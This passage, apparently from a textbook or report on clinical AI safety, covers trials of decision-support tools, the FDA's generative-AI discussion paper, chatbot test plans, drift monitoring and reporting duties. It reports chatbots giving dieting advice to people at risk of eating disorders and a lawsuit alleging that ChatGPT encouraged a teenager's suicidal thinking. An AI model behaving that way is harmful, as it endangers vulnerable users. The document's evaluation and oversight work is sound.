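The record review by Agweyu and colleagues covered July to September 2024. It found 115 potentially harmful recommendations, 67 of which appeared fully or partly in the clinicians' final notes. The most common problem was an unsuitable drug (54 cases), followed by failure to mention a critical alternative diagnosis (37 cases).

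The clinicians' own notes were a bigger source of danger. Before the tool gave advice, 547 of the 1,469 records (37%) already contained a safety concern, and in 137 of them the possible harm was severe or life-threatening. The tool helped remove the risk completely in 67 cases and partly in another 51. In 362 cases, it gave helpful advice but the clinician continued with a potentially harmful plan.

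*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* reports an earlier audit in which Penda's own quality team checked 100 cases soon after launch and found no unsafe advice in the 99 it could score. If 7.8% of recommendations were harmful, the chance of finding none in 99 would be about 1 in 3,000, so the two groups of reviewers probably judged harm differently. Before comparing such figures, a hospital should find out who reviewed the cases and what they counted as harmful.

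Penda then redesigned the tool. The new version checks the notes as the clinician works, and the clinician must acknowledge a red alert before continuing. In early tests, closing one red alert could trigger another before the clinician had finished typing, a fault that only appears in use. The team fixed this and made the tool less strict about incomplete patient histories.

The larger study of the new version found fewer errors, but OpenAI employees were among its authors. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients, a difference that could be due to chance.

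For the randomised trial, Agweyu and colleagues assigned 52 clinicians to use the new version and 51 to work without it, between April and July 2025. Treatment failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 whose clinicians did not.

Those raw figures slightly favour working without the tool. But clinics contributed unevenly to the two groups, and one had 585 patients in the control group and only 90 in the group with the tool. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (95% confidence interval: 45% lower to 8% higher). The tool may therefore have helped a little, had no effect or done slight harm.

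The trial did find better notes, diagnoses and treatment plans. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 195 of the 1,000 cases, which may be one reason patients' outcomes barely changed.

### How both findings can hold

The tool changed between the record review and the trial, but the two results would be compatible even if it hadn't, because the review counted bad advice and the trial measured patient outcomes.

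Suppose that one in 50 harmful recommendations that reach the notes leads to a treatment failure. In the record review, 67 of 1,469 consultations had such a recommendation, so the tool would cause about 0.9 failures per 1,000 patients. Suppose also that one in 50 of the 118 cases where the tool reduced a risk would otherwise have led to a failure. The tool would then prevent about 1.6 failures per 1,000 patients. The net effect would be 0.7 fewer failures per 1,000, far too small to detect in this trial, which was designed to detect a fall from 20 per 1,000 to 10.

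In this example, the tool hurts some patients even though patients as a group do slightly better. A trial that compares averages can't identify the patients who were hurt. Makers therefore need to keep reviewing harmful advice after a reassuring trial, as well as tracking outcomes.

The trial's reviewers attributed none of its 27 hospitalisations and 6 deaths to the tool. With about 4,700 patients exposed, the true rate of serious injury from the tool could still plausibly be as high as 64 in 100,000. The tool's users were trained clinicians who could reject its advice, so the result is weak evidence about patients who use a chatbot alone.

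### Chatbots and mental health

Tessa, an eating-disorder chatbot, shows the danger of a supplier changing a product after it has been tested. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues developed it with scripted replies. In *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2022), they reported that it reduced concerns about weight and shape in a randomised trial of 700 women at risk of an eating disorder. The National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, offered Tessa on its website and in 2023 decided to close its human-staffed helpline. That May, users reported that Tessa had given them dieting advice, which can be dangerous for people with eating disorders, and the charity took it down. Cass, the company that ran the chatbot, had added generative AI, so the trial's results no longer applied to the version people were using. The charity said it hadn't known about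 the change.

A chatbot built and supervised for therapy can help. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) tested a chatbot called Therabot on 210 adults. Symptoms of depression and anxiety improved more in those who used it for four weeks than in those on a waiting list. But researchers watched the conversations and could step in, and treatments tend to look better when compared with a waiting list than with another treatment.

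General chatbots don't have that supervision, though many people in distress use them. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users, or over a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The estimate doesn't show whether the chatbot helped or hurt them. OpenAI had acknowledged in August that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. In the 2026 test of ChatGPT Health, messages directing users to crisis support appeared inconsistently in cases involving suicidal thoughts.

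Several families have sued chatbot companies. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thinking and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies that it caused his death and says ChatGPT repeatedly directed him to seek help. In an earlier case, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. In May 2025 a judge let most of that case proceed, ruling only that the claims could be valid if the alleged facts were true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot caused the death.

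The chat logs in such cases can show what a chatbot wrote, but it is much harder to show that the chatbot caused a death, because people who are already in crisis may use chatbots more. Makers can test whether their chatbots recognise a crisis before that question is settled. The FDA's digital health advisers discussed mental health devices in 2025, according to MedTech Dive, but many general chatbots are sold for other purposes, so the agency may never review them.

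### The FDA's discussion paper

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which sets no policy. The agency explains on its page for the paper that it is neither draft nor final guidance and doesn't address whether the FDA has the legal power to do what the paper discusses. The FDA asked 26 questions in the paper and accepted public comments until 19 October.

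It outlines a way to rate risk on two axes. The first is how independently the software acts. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four levels: giving information, directing someone to act, acting under a professional's supervision and acting alone. The second is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Advice to put hydrocortisone cream on a poison ivy rash would rank low, while advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care would rank high.

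Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that a chatbot's risk can be higher than its label suggests. Adding "talk to your doctor" wouldn't make a directive answer less directive, and software for patients might rank as higher risk because patients can't check the output. A conversation that begins with general information can also drift into telling someone what to do, so the FDA would consider how a realistic conversation develops. Sending everyone to hospital would also count as a failure.

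This approach suits chatbots better than one that relies on the maker's description. But Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the approach doesn't specify which software counts as a device or how the ratings correspond to classes I to III. A chatbot sold as a wellness product could still escape review.

The FDA is considering *competency-based evaluation* for testing products before sale. It is modelled on how doctors qualify and would have two stages. In the *benchmarking* stage, which resembles an exam, the maker would run the product through large sets of test cases. The paper suggests ten areas to test, including recognising emergencies, staying within the intended use, asking useful questions, calculating doses and giving consistent answers when the wording changes. The maker would have to test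 the finished product, since the instructions and safeguards around a model affect what users see.

*Clinical confirmation* resembles supervised practice. From least to most demanding, the options are:

- testing on past patients' inputs
- a silent trial
- conversations with actors playing patients
- clinicians' review of real cases
- a study that follows patients, which could be a randomised trial.

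The FDA doesn't expect every device to need the last of these. But Bean and colleagues' results strongly support testing patient-facing chatbots with ordinary users, since neither exam questions nor simulated users predicted how those users would do.

The paper also allows another language model to grade the answers if it meets the same standards of independence as a human expert. In the Kenyan study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, grading by physicians showed 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool, while grading by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 showed 22% fewer. We can't be sure which is closer to the truth, but the gap suggests caution, because a maker could get a better result by choosing the grader that shows the larger reduction.

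### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring after

According to the paper, the FDA might accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale if the maker monitors it closely afterwards. Monitoring could include repeating the benchmarks, having clinicians review samples of real conversations and checking for a decline in performance. The FDA also asks how to divide this work among makers, hospitals and others.

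Innolitics, which helps companies bring medical software to market, strongly supports trading some study before sale for monitoring afterward. It argues that a study before sale tests one frozen version and can bankrupt a small company, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. It is right about the limits of testing one version when products change often. But the trade would save money for companies such as Innolitics' clients while patients bore more of the risk. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) notes that the FDA has endorsed a similar trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

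Monitoring is a fair substitute only if it would find the harm. Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 conversations a month and gives dangerous advice in one of every 1,000. Clinicians who review a random 300 conversations have a 74% chance of finding none of the 100 dangerous ones. Reviewing conversations that mention chest pain or self-harm would find more. Even then, the maker usually won't know what the user did next. Relying on monitoring therefore makes more sense for a tool used in clinics, where staff can follow up with patients, than for a chatbot used anonymously at home.

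The FDA suggests that developers whose models are used in other companies' products could voluntarily submit a *foundation model master file*, with confidential information about training data, known health-related failures and plans for notifying customers of updates. Device makers could then refer to the file in their own applications, with the developer's permission. The file wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use. The FDA recognises that developers have little incentive to disclose this information, so hospitals and device makers may do better to demand it in contracts.

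The paper discusses *agents* separately but proposes no separate rules for them. Agents are AI systems that plan and carry out several steps, such as reading a record, ordering a test and booking an appointment. An early mistake can affect all the later steps before anyone checks. Innolitics reports that the FDA would test whether an agent detects when one of its tools fails, and whether it stops for human approval before doing something irreversible.

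Formal policy could be years away, according to Covington, but the FDA can still authorise individual products. In December 2025 it cleared UpDoc, which uses a language model for conversation and a fixed protocol for medical decisions, under a clinician's supervision. This design leaves much less to test because the model can't create treatment rules.

### A test plan for a patient-facing chatbot

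Suppose a group of clinics wants to offer a chatbot that tells adults whether to treat a symptom at home, book an appointment or seek emergency care. The clinics could set pass marks like these before testing begins.

| Test | Method | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies | 100 scenarios, each worded five ways and run 60 times | Emergency advice in at least 99% of runs overall and 95% for every wording |
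| Minor problems | 100 scenarios, each worded five ways and run 60 times | Emergency advice in no more than 5% of runs |
| Long conversations | The same emergency appears in message 3, 30 or 100 | Recognition falls by no more than 1 percentage point |
| Realistic users | 800 people randomly assigned to the chatbot or their usual sources | More people choose the right action, and no more underestimate an emergency |
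| Escalation to a person | Staged emergencies, day and night | A nurse joins within two minutes in 95% of cases |

*Repeated runs* can reveal failures that a single run would probably miss. If the chatbot mishandles a particular message 5% of the time, one run has a 5% chance of revealing the problem, while 60 runs have about a 95% chance. But repeating the same scenario can't make up for scenarios that nobody thought of. Emergency doctors should therefore write some of them from real cases in which patients described their symptoms vaguely or played them down. The clinics should keep these scenarios private, because a published test can end up in a model's training data.

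The limit on *unnecessary emergency advice* still allows many false alarms. If 2% of 10,000 users have an emergency and the chatbot recognises 99% of these, it correctly sends 198 people to hospital. If it also wrongly sends 5% of the other 9,800, that adds 490 people. The clinics should agree on the limit with the local emergency department, which has to see everyone the chatbot sends.

*Long conversations* need separate test scripts. In one, the user might discuss insomnia for an hour, mention chest pain in passing and then return to the insomnia. In another, the user might insist that a friend with the same symptoms was fine. To test how a model responds to a mental health crisis, trained testers should play someone who hints at suicidal thoughts after a long and friendly conversation, because recruiting people in crisis would be unethical.

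The *realistic users* should include older people, people who read poorly and people who use the chatbot in a second language. The clinics could show them a short film of someone with symptoms, since a written scenario supplies medical words a patient might not know. Participants then decide what the person should do, and the researchers score that decision instead of the chatbot's text. If 43% of people choose correctly with their usual sources, as in Bean and colleagues' trial, a test with about 390 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 53%. That sample is too small to compare every age or language group, so the clinics might need to recruit more people from the groups they worry about most.

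*Escalation* should be tested all the way to a human. Suppose the chatbot recognises 99% of emergencies, 60% of those users agree to talk to a nurse, and a nurse answers 90% of them in time. Only 53% of people with an emergency then reach a nurse in time. Improving recognition further would barely help. The clinics would gain more by having the nurse join the existing chat, so users don't have to phone and explain everything again. They also need a plan for users who refuse help or stop replying.

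If the chatbot passes, nurses could spend the first few weeks approving each answer before patients see it. The clinics could then release the chatbot to a small group of patients and call them after 3 and 14 days, as the Kenyan researchers did, to ask what they had done and whether they had got better.

These results apply only to one version of the model, with one set of instructions and settings. The clinics should record that version and require the supplier to announce changes. They should also rerun 200 of the emergency conversations every night. If the failure rate rose from 1% to 5%, they would see about ten failures that night instead of two. If the supplier can replace the model without notice, the clinics should choose another supplier or keep a nurse between the chatbot and the patient.

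## Monitoring a system in use

Patients, equipment and treatments change after a system's release, so its performance can drift. Monitoring means measuring the system's behaviour regularly and deciding in advance which results will require action.

### What to track

A hospital using the hypothetical sepsis alert gets some kinds of evidence much sooner than others.

| What to track | Examples | When the hospital knows |
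|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Share of patients with no blood count, average age, units of each test | Within hours |
| Outputs | Alerts per 100 patients, share who get "no score" | The same day |
| Staff responses | Minutes until a nurse examines the patient, alerts nobody answers | Within days |
| Outcomes | Confirmed sepsis, moves to intensive care, deaths | After days or weeks, once someone has reviewed the records |
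| Subgroups | All of these by age, sex, language and ward | After months, or more than a year |

The early signals are the hardest to interpret. If the share of patients with no blood count jumps from 5% to 30% overnight, something has probably broken, and the hospital can fix it before anyone gets hurt. But a rise in patients' average age may not affect accuracy. Outcomes are more informative, but they arrive late. The hospital also has to look for sepsis in a sample of patients who set off no alert, because reviewing the alerts can't reveal missed cases.

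Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose choosing a response to each signal in advance. If waiting times pass an agreed limit, for example, the hospital might raise the alert threshold, add staff or return to an earlier version. They let each hospital set its own limits, because the acceptable rate of delays or errors depends on how the system is used and on staffing.

### How long a fall takes to detect

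Suppose the alert sounds 20 times a week at a small hospital, and 30% of the alerts are correct. The hospital wants to know if this positive predictive value falls to 20%. The number of alerts it has to review is roughly:

*n* = [*z*₁√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + *z*₂√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₀ is 0.30 and *p*₁ is 0.20. Setting *z*₁ to 1.645 gives a 5% chance of raising the alarm when nothing has changed, and setting *z*₂ to 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The hospital would then need about 119 alerts, which takes six weeks to collect. Collecting that many from a subgroup that supplies a tenth of the alerts takes over a year. Detecting a smaller fall, from 30% to 25%, would require about 500 alerts, or 25 weeks.

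Repeating the test makes a false alarm more likely. A hospital that ran it every six weeks would run about nine tests a year. If each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year would be 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%.

A *control chart* is designed for repeated checks. The simplest kind plots a percentage over time and signals when it moves more than three standard deviations from its usual level. This works well for frequent events, but not for 20 alerts a week. With so few alerts, the weekly share of correct ones varies so much by chance that the lower limit falls below zero, so the chart wouldn't signal even if every alert in a week was false.

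A *cumulative sum* chart solves this by adding up evidence from one alert to the next. The score starts at zero and never goes below it. Each false alert adds ln(0.8/0.7), or about 0.13, and each correct one subtracts ln(0.3/0.2), or about 0.41. These amounts reflect how likely each result is at a positive predictive value of 20% compared with 30%. If the hospital investigates whenever the score reaches 4, it will get a false alarm about once every two years and detect a fall to 20% after about six weeks on average. Staff can check the score after every alert without adding false alarms.

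No chart can make up for too few cases in a small subgroup, but a hospital can pool its results with those of other hospitals and watch faster signals, such as how often the alert sounds for patients over 80. *Emerging algorithmic bias* describes a useful design for a large health system, in which researchers checked surgical risk models every quarter for ten years, both overall and by race and sex.

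### A sepsis alert switched off

In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan's hospital paused its Epic sepsis alerts because nurses were getting too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) found that alerts increased at other hospitals too. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases to 21% three weeks after. The daily number of alerts rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

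The hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so their remaining patients were sicker on average. The researchers didn't measure accuracy, and many of the extra alerts may have been correct. Even correct alerts might not have helped, because hospitals usually design their response to sepsis around bacterial infections.

A simple control chart could have given an early warning here. A hospital that normally has 500 patients and follows the average pattern in the study would have about 340 two weeks after its first case. The upper limit for the share of patients with an alert would then be 9% plus 4.7 percentage points, or 13.7%. The actual share that week was 15%, so the chart would have signalled a week before the share reached 21%. In practice, the hospital should set its limits from its own past variation, because the same patients often set off alerts several days in a row.

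Other systems held up better during the pandemic. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested models for sepsis, delirium and kidney injury on later records from two German hospitals. AUC did not change significantly, and there was no surge in alerts. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium, but not enough to change the models' estimated usefulness for decisions. The study used stored records, so its results don't reflect nurses' reactions. Several of the researchers worked for Dedalus HealthCare, a health software company.

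### More false positives at the Veterans Health Administration

The Veterans Health Administration, which cares for former members of the US armed forces, runs a model that estimates the chance of going to hospital or dying within 90 days for each of more than 5 million patients. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) reports how the model performed on scores from 2016 to 2020, counting the top tenth of patients as high-risk.

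| | 2016 scores | 2020 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who went to hospital or died within 90 days | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| Positive predictive value | 18.3% | 14.3% |
| Healthy patients wrongly flagged | 8.5% | 8.8% |

A small increase in the share of patients wrongly flagged meant 18,288 more false positives across the whole population. AUC stayed stable, so a hospital that tracked only AUC would have missed the change. The scores did not drift significantly between 2016 and 2018. Positive predictive value then dropped to 15.7% for the 2019 scores, whose outcomes the researchers measured in March 2020, as the pandemic was beginning. It fell to 14.3% for the 2020 scores.

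The model probably hadn't become much worse at ranking patients, since it caught about 48% of cases in both years. Because it always flags a tenth of patients, its positive predictive value has to fall when fewer people go to hospital or die. With sensitivity unchanged, the drop in the rate of these outcomes from 3.8% to 3.0% would by itself have lowered that value to about 14.4%, which accounts for almost the whole fall. Kolla and colleagues also suspected changes in the model's inputs, such as the number of clinic visits, but removing the suspect inputs and retraining didn't reduce the drift.

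Some of the extra false positives may also have been seriously ill people who stayed away from hospitals during the pandemic, which would have made the label a worse proxy for illness. Before retraining a model, its owners should therefore check whether the patients changed, what the outcome measures changed, or the model itself got worse.

The false positives also distorted a measure of the quality of care. The health service tracks the share of high-risk patients who see a palliative care team, which helps seriously ill people with symptoms and planning. That share barely changed, from 2.9% in 2018 to 2.8% in 2020. But among the high-risk patients who had such a visit, the share who neither went to hospital nor died within 90 days rose from 61% to 69%. Some of those who avoided both may still have benefited from the visit.

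### When updating helps

Drift can also build up without a pandemic. In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (2022), researchers trained an intensive-care sepsis model on patients from 2008 to 2010 and applied it to patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, the model produced seven more false positives and missed one more case than it had in the earlier period.

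Retraining can recover some of the loss. In *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift*, Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2022) studied 141,696 patients at the University of Kansas Medical Center. They trained models on records from 2010 and 2011 to predict kidney injury, then tested them on each year up to 2017. Refitting the models on newer records improved AUC by as much as 0.051, and the gain tended to grow each year.

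But refitting a model on new data doesn't always improve it. When the researchers used only a quarter of each year's training records, the original model for any kidney injury beat the refitted one until 2014. For the most severe injuries, refitting added little even with more data. A model that combined old and new records did better than either. All of these tests used stored records, so they can't show whether the updates would have helped patients.

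Very frequent updates may do little to improve a model's performance. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026) examines a model that predicts which emergency patients will need a hospital bed. Over six simulated years, its AUC averaged 0.875 without updates, 0.893 with retraining every six months and 0.892 with retraining every three months. Since each update needs safety checks, updating twice a year would be the better choice here.

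### When a prevented case looks like a false alarm

Once staff act on an alert, the outcomes no longer show how good its predictions were. Suppose the sepsis alert sounds for 100 patients, 30 of whom would develop sepsis without treatment. Staff treat the infections quickly, and ten of the 30 never develop sepsis. The records show 20 correct alerts and 80 false ones, so the positive predictive value appears to have fallen from 30% to 20%. The cumulative sum chart would raise an alarm, and the hospital might switch off an alert that was preventing ten cases of sepsis for every 100 alerts.

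The bias can also make an alert seem more accurate than it is, if the hospital counts the tests and antibiotics that follow it as signs of sepsis. Independent reviewers can correct for this by judging cases from symptoms and test results, but they can't tell which of the patients who stayed healthy would have become ill without treatment.

Retraining on these records can make a model worse. It learns that the kinds of patients who used to be in danger now do well, but not that the alert is the reason. The pneumonia model had the same problem with asthma, but here the model's own success causes it. Akhil Vaid and colleagues estimated the effect from 130,000 intensive-care admissions. According to HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting*, a model that predicts deaths lost 9% to 39% of specificity after one retraining, with sensitivity held at 90%.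 One model can also spoil the data for another. The same kind of model lost 8% to 15% of specificity when it was built after a kidney-injury model was already in use.

### Harmful predictions that come true

Good results can be misleading too. A model can harm patients and still keep a high AUC, or even gain a higher one, as *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves mathematically. In the paper's main example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to give it only to the patients likely to live longest, using a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours usually die sooner, so they stop getting radiotherapy, even though they needed it most because fast-growing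 tumours respond better to it.

Suppose 100 patients have fast-growing tumours and 100 have slow-growing ones. With radiotherapy, 40 patients in the fast-growing group and 70 in the slow-growing group would be alive after six months. Without it, 20 and 65 would be.

| Who gets radiotherapy | Alive, fast group | Alive, slow group | Total alive | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 40 | 70 | 110 | 0.65 |
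| Only the slow group, as the model suggests | 20 | 70 | 90 | 0.75 |
| Only the fast group | 40 | 65 | 105 | 0.63 |

The AUC comes from comparing every survivor with every patient who died, counting ties as half. Under the model's policy, 70 survivors and 30 of the dead come from the slow group, while 20 survivors and 80 of the dead come from the fast group. The AUC is therefore:

[70 × 80 + ½ × (70 × 30 + 20 × 80)] / (90 × 110) = 0.75

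The model's policy causes 20 extra deaths over those six months, yet it raises the AUC from 0.65 to 0.75. If the hospital wants to treat fewer people, it could withhold radiotherapy from the slow group instead, which would cause five extra deaths rather than 20. That policy has the lowest AUC of the three and the model's policy has the highest, so a hospital that judged them by AUC would choose the one that causes the most deaths.

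The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The model divides patients into two groups, and treatment is a yes-or-no choice.
- Before the model, doctors treated either everyone or no one.
- The model changes the treatment of only one group.
- The mix of patients stays the same.
- In neither group is the outcome certain.

If the treatment helps both groups and the hospital gives it only to patients with a good predicted outcome, AUC can't fall. The model harms the group with the worse outlook if the hospital used to treat everyone, because those patients lose an effective treatment. If the hospital used to treat no one, the group with the better outlook gains the treatment and nobody loses it. The gap between the groups widens in both cases, and AUC goes up.

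Under the same assumptions, van Amsterdam and colleagues show how to interpret a change in AUC.

| Whom the hospital treats with the model | Whom it treated before | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
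| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The sepsis alert is closest to the last row, because it leads to extra care for high-risk patients. If that care works, their outcomes become more like other patients' outcomes and AUC falls.

A loss of calibration shows that something changed, but not whether the change was good. The radiotherapy model predicted 40% survival for the fast group, but only 20% survived once treatment stopped. If the maker retrains the model on the new records, it will correctly predict 20% and appear to justify withholding treatment. The researchers also proved that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, either it changed nobody's treatment or it changed treatment only where treatment makes no difference. Perfectly stable calibration is therefore a poor goal for a system that should improve care.

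These results apply to a much simpler setting than a real hospital, where doctors rarely treat everyone or no one, often ignore a model's predictions, and see a changing mix of patients. The researchers recommend their table only for checking afterwards whether a model may have hurt patients, not for evaluating new models. The danger is still realistic, because doctors already use prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. In the researchers' simulations, a harmful model's AUC could rise by more than 0.1 without unusually large treatment effects.

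### Finding out whether patients benefit

A hospital could compare patients' outcomes before and after it introduces a system. This is better than tracking accuracy alone, but something else might have changed the outcomes. If deaths fall after the sepsis alert arrives, the reason might be new antibiotics or a mild winter. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer a trial that randomly gives some caregivers access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

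Such trials need many patients because people treated on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes. If each ward has *m* patients and *ρ* measures how alike their outcomes are, the trial needs 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ* times as many patients as one that randomises individuals. With 1,000 patients per ward and a *ρ* of 0.01, that is about 11 times as many. Adding wards helps more than adding patients to the same wards. The comparison also ends once every ward has the alert, so it can't detect later drift.

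A hospital can keep testing a sepsis alert by hiding it from staff for a random group of patients, while the software still calculates everyone's score. If 30% of patients with hidden alerts develop sepsis, compared with 20% of those with visible alerts, the model is still accurate and the alert is preventing cases. If the rate is 20% in both groups, the predictions have probably deteriorated and the alert isn't preventing cases.

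The ethical problem is that some patients may get sepsis because nobody saw their alert. A hospital that hid half its alerts would need to hide about 231 to distinguish 30% from 20% with the same error rates as before. At 20 alerts a week, that would take 23 weeks, and if showing the alerts prevents ten cases per 100, about 23 patients would develop sepsis that staff could have prevented. Hiding one alert in ten would reduce this to about 12 patients, but the test would take more than a year.

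Withholding alerts for some patients is hard to justify when good evidence already shows that the alerts work. It is easier to justify when nobody knows whether they help, since they may be taking nurses away from sicker patients. An ethics committee should approve the plan, and an independent group should be able to stop it early. Nurses should continue their usual checks on everyone. The hospital could also always show alerts with very high scores, though the results would then apply only to patients with lower scores.

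A hospital can also estimate an alert's effect without hiding any alerts. If the alert sounds at a risk of 20%, patients who score 19% and 21% are probably very similar, but only the second group gets an alert. Comparing the two groups' outcomes estimates the alert's effect on patients near the threshold. This comparison needs many patients, and it can't show the alert's effect on those at much higher risk.

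Developers could avoid part of the problem by predicting what would happen to a patient with and without treatment. The radiotherapy model would then have shown that the fast group would lose more by going untreated. But these predictions require either large trials or records of every important reason why doctors treated some patients and not others, and few hospitals have such records.

### Legal duties to monitor

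EU device law requires every maker to monitor its devices after sale. The maker must collect data on safety and performance throughout a device's life and use them to update its risk analysis and clinical evaluation. Its monitoring plan must include indicators and threshold values for deciding whether the benefits still outweigh the risks. The maker must also update a safety report at least once a year for devices in classes IIb and III, which include the sepsis alert, and at least every two years for devices in class IIa.

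The AI Act will add to these duties for medical devices in August 2028. Makers of high-risk systems will have to actively collect and analyse performance data and, where relevant, study how a system interacts with other AI. That could cover cases like the kidney-injury model that spoiled the data used to predict deaths. Hospitals will have to monitor systems according to the maker's instructions and tell the maker about risks. Makers will be able to combine this work with the monitoring that device law already requires.

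The United States does not generally require makers of AI devices to keep measuring the devices' accuracy. Makers have to investigate complaints, correct defects and report certain injuries, but a slow rise in missed sepsis cases might never lead to a complaint. For particular devices, the FDA can make further studies a condition of premarket approval, include monitoring in the special controls for that type of device, or order a study if the failure of a class II or III device would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. Few AI devices go through premarket approval, so for most, any duty to monitor performance depends on special controls or an order. Device law imposes no such duty on makers of software that falls outside it.

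On 30 September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in actual use. Its questions covered which measures and data sources organisations use, what prompts them to investigate further, and how people's use of a device affects the results. The request created no new duties, and comments closed on 1 December 2025.

The FDA has since given ECRI, an American nonprofit that works on the safety of medical devices, a contract to help develop a framework for evaluating AI devices in use. Marcus Schabacker, who runs ECRI, announced the contract on 18 November 2026. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI is looking for hospitals to help build the framework, which should measure devices over time in the places where clinicians use them. Schabacker did not give the contract's value, a timetable or the names of any hospitals.

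What the hospitals measure will matter as much as how many take part. Van Amsterdam and colleagues criticised the FDA's earlier principles for concentrating on predictive performance, which can improve while patients get worse. ECRI's hospitals could detect that kind of harm if they also record patients' treatments and outcomes, and introduce some devices in random order.

Schabacker also urged hospitals to decide, before they introduce a device, who has the authority to intervene when something goes wrong. The nurse in charge might be able to mute the sepsis alert on one ward, while a medical director decides whether to suspend it across the hospital. Someone also has to decide when it is safe to turn the alert back on and how staff will detect sepsis in the meantime.

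## Reporting injuries and recalling devices

Monitoring looks for patterns across many patients, but sometimes the first sign of trouble is one injured patient. Suppose a 71-year-old on a general ward goes into septic shock overnight. The sepsis alert never sounded, and the nurse remembers seeing a low score that evening. The patient recovers after a week in intensive care. Nobody knows yet whether the software contributed to the harm.

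### After a suspected injury

Sebin and Karaman Sebin list the responses to a harmful event: contain it, judge what happened and report it, correct the system and test it again, and, if necessary, return to an earlier version or withdraw the system. The hospital also has to save the evidence before anyone changes it.

*Containing* the problem means protecting the other patients, so staff should check everyone's scores from the same night. If a change in laboratory units has made dozens of scores too low, the hospital should switch the alert off and start regular manual checks. If only one score looks wrong, switching off an alert that catches most cases could hurt more people than it protects. The hospital might instead tell nurses not to rely on low scores while it investigates.

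Evidence of a software fault can disappear quickly, because an automatic update may replace the software that same night, whereas a faulty infusion pump can be kept in a cupboard until an engineer comes. Patient records can also be misleading. A blood result that arrives at 11 p.m. may appear in the record under 6 p.m., when the nurse took the sample, so anyone looking the next day would think the software had it all evening. The hospital therefore needs to save the software version, the threshold, each input with the time it reached the software, and what the nurse's screen showed. Because a language model's replies vary, the hospital should also save the model's instructions and settings and a log of the whole conversation, which the doctors in the bromide case did not have.

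Investigators can then rerun the saved version on the saved inputs. Suppose they find that the patient's new blood count was late, and that the software used the previous day's count instead of showing "no score". The patient scored 8% but would have scored 31% with the new count, above the threshold of 20%. So the output was wrong, but they still have to ask whether an alert would have changed what the staff did, and whether earlier treatment would have prevented the shock. The nurse can help with the first question, though often nobody can answer the second with confidence.

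Hospitals and device makers shouldn't wait for certainty before reporting an injury. American makers must report when a device "may have caused or contributed to" a death or serious injury, and filing a report isn't an admission of fault.

### Who has to report, and by when

The American deadlines for reporting injuries and malfunctions come from the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*. The table adds the American rule on corrections and the European rules.

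| Law | Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | Maker | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause one if it happened again | FDA | 30 days |
| US | Maker | An event that needs action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or one the FDA designates | FDA | 5 working days |
| US | Hospital | Death | FDA and maker | 10 working days |
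| US | Hospital | Serious injury | Maker, or the FDA if the maker is unknown | 10 working days |
| US | Maker | Correction or removal of a device to reduce a health risk | FDA | 10 working days after starting it |
| EU device law | Maker | Serious incident | National authority | 15 days |
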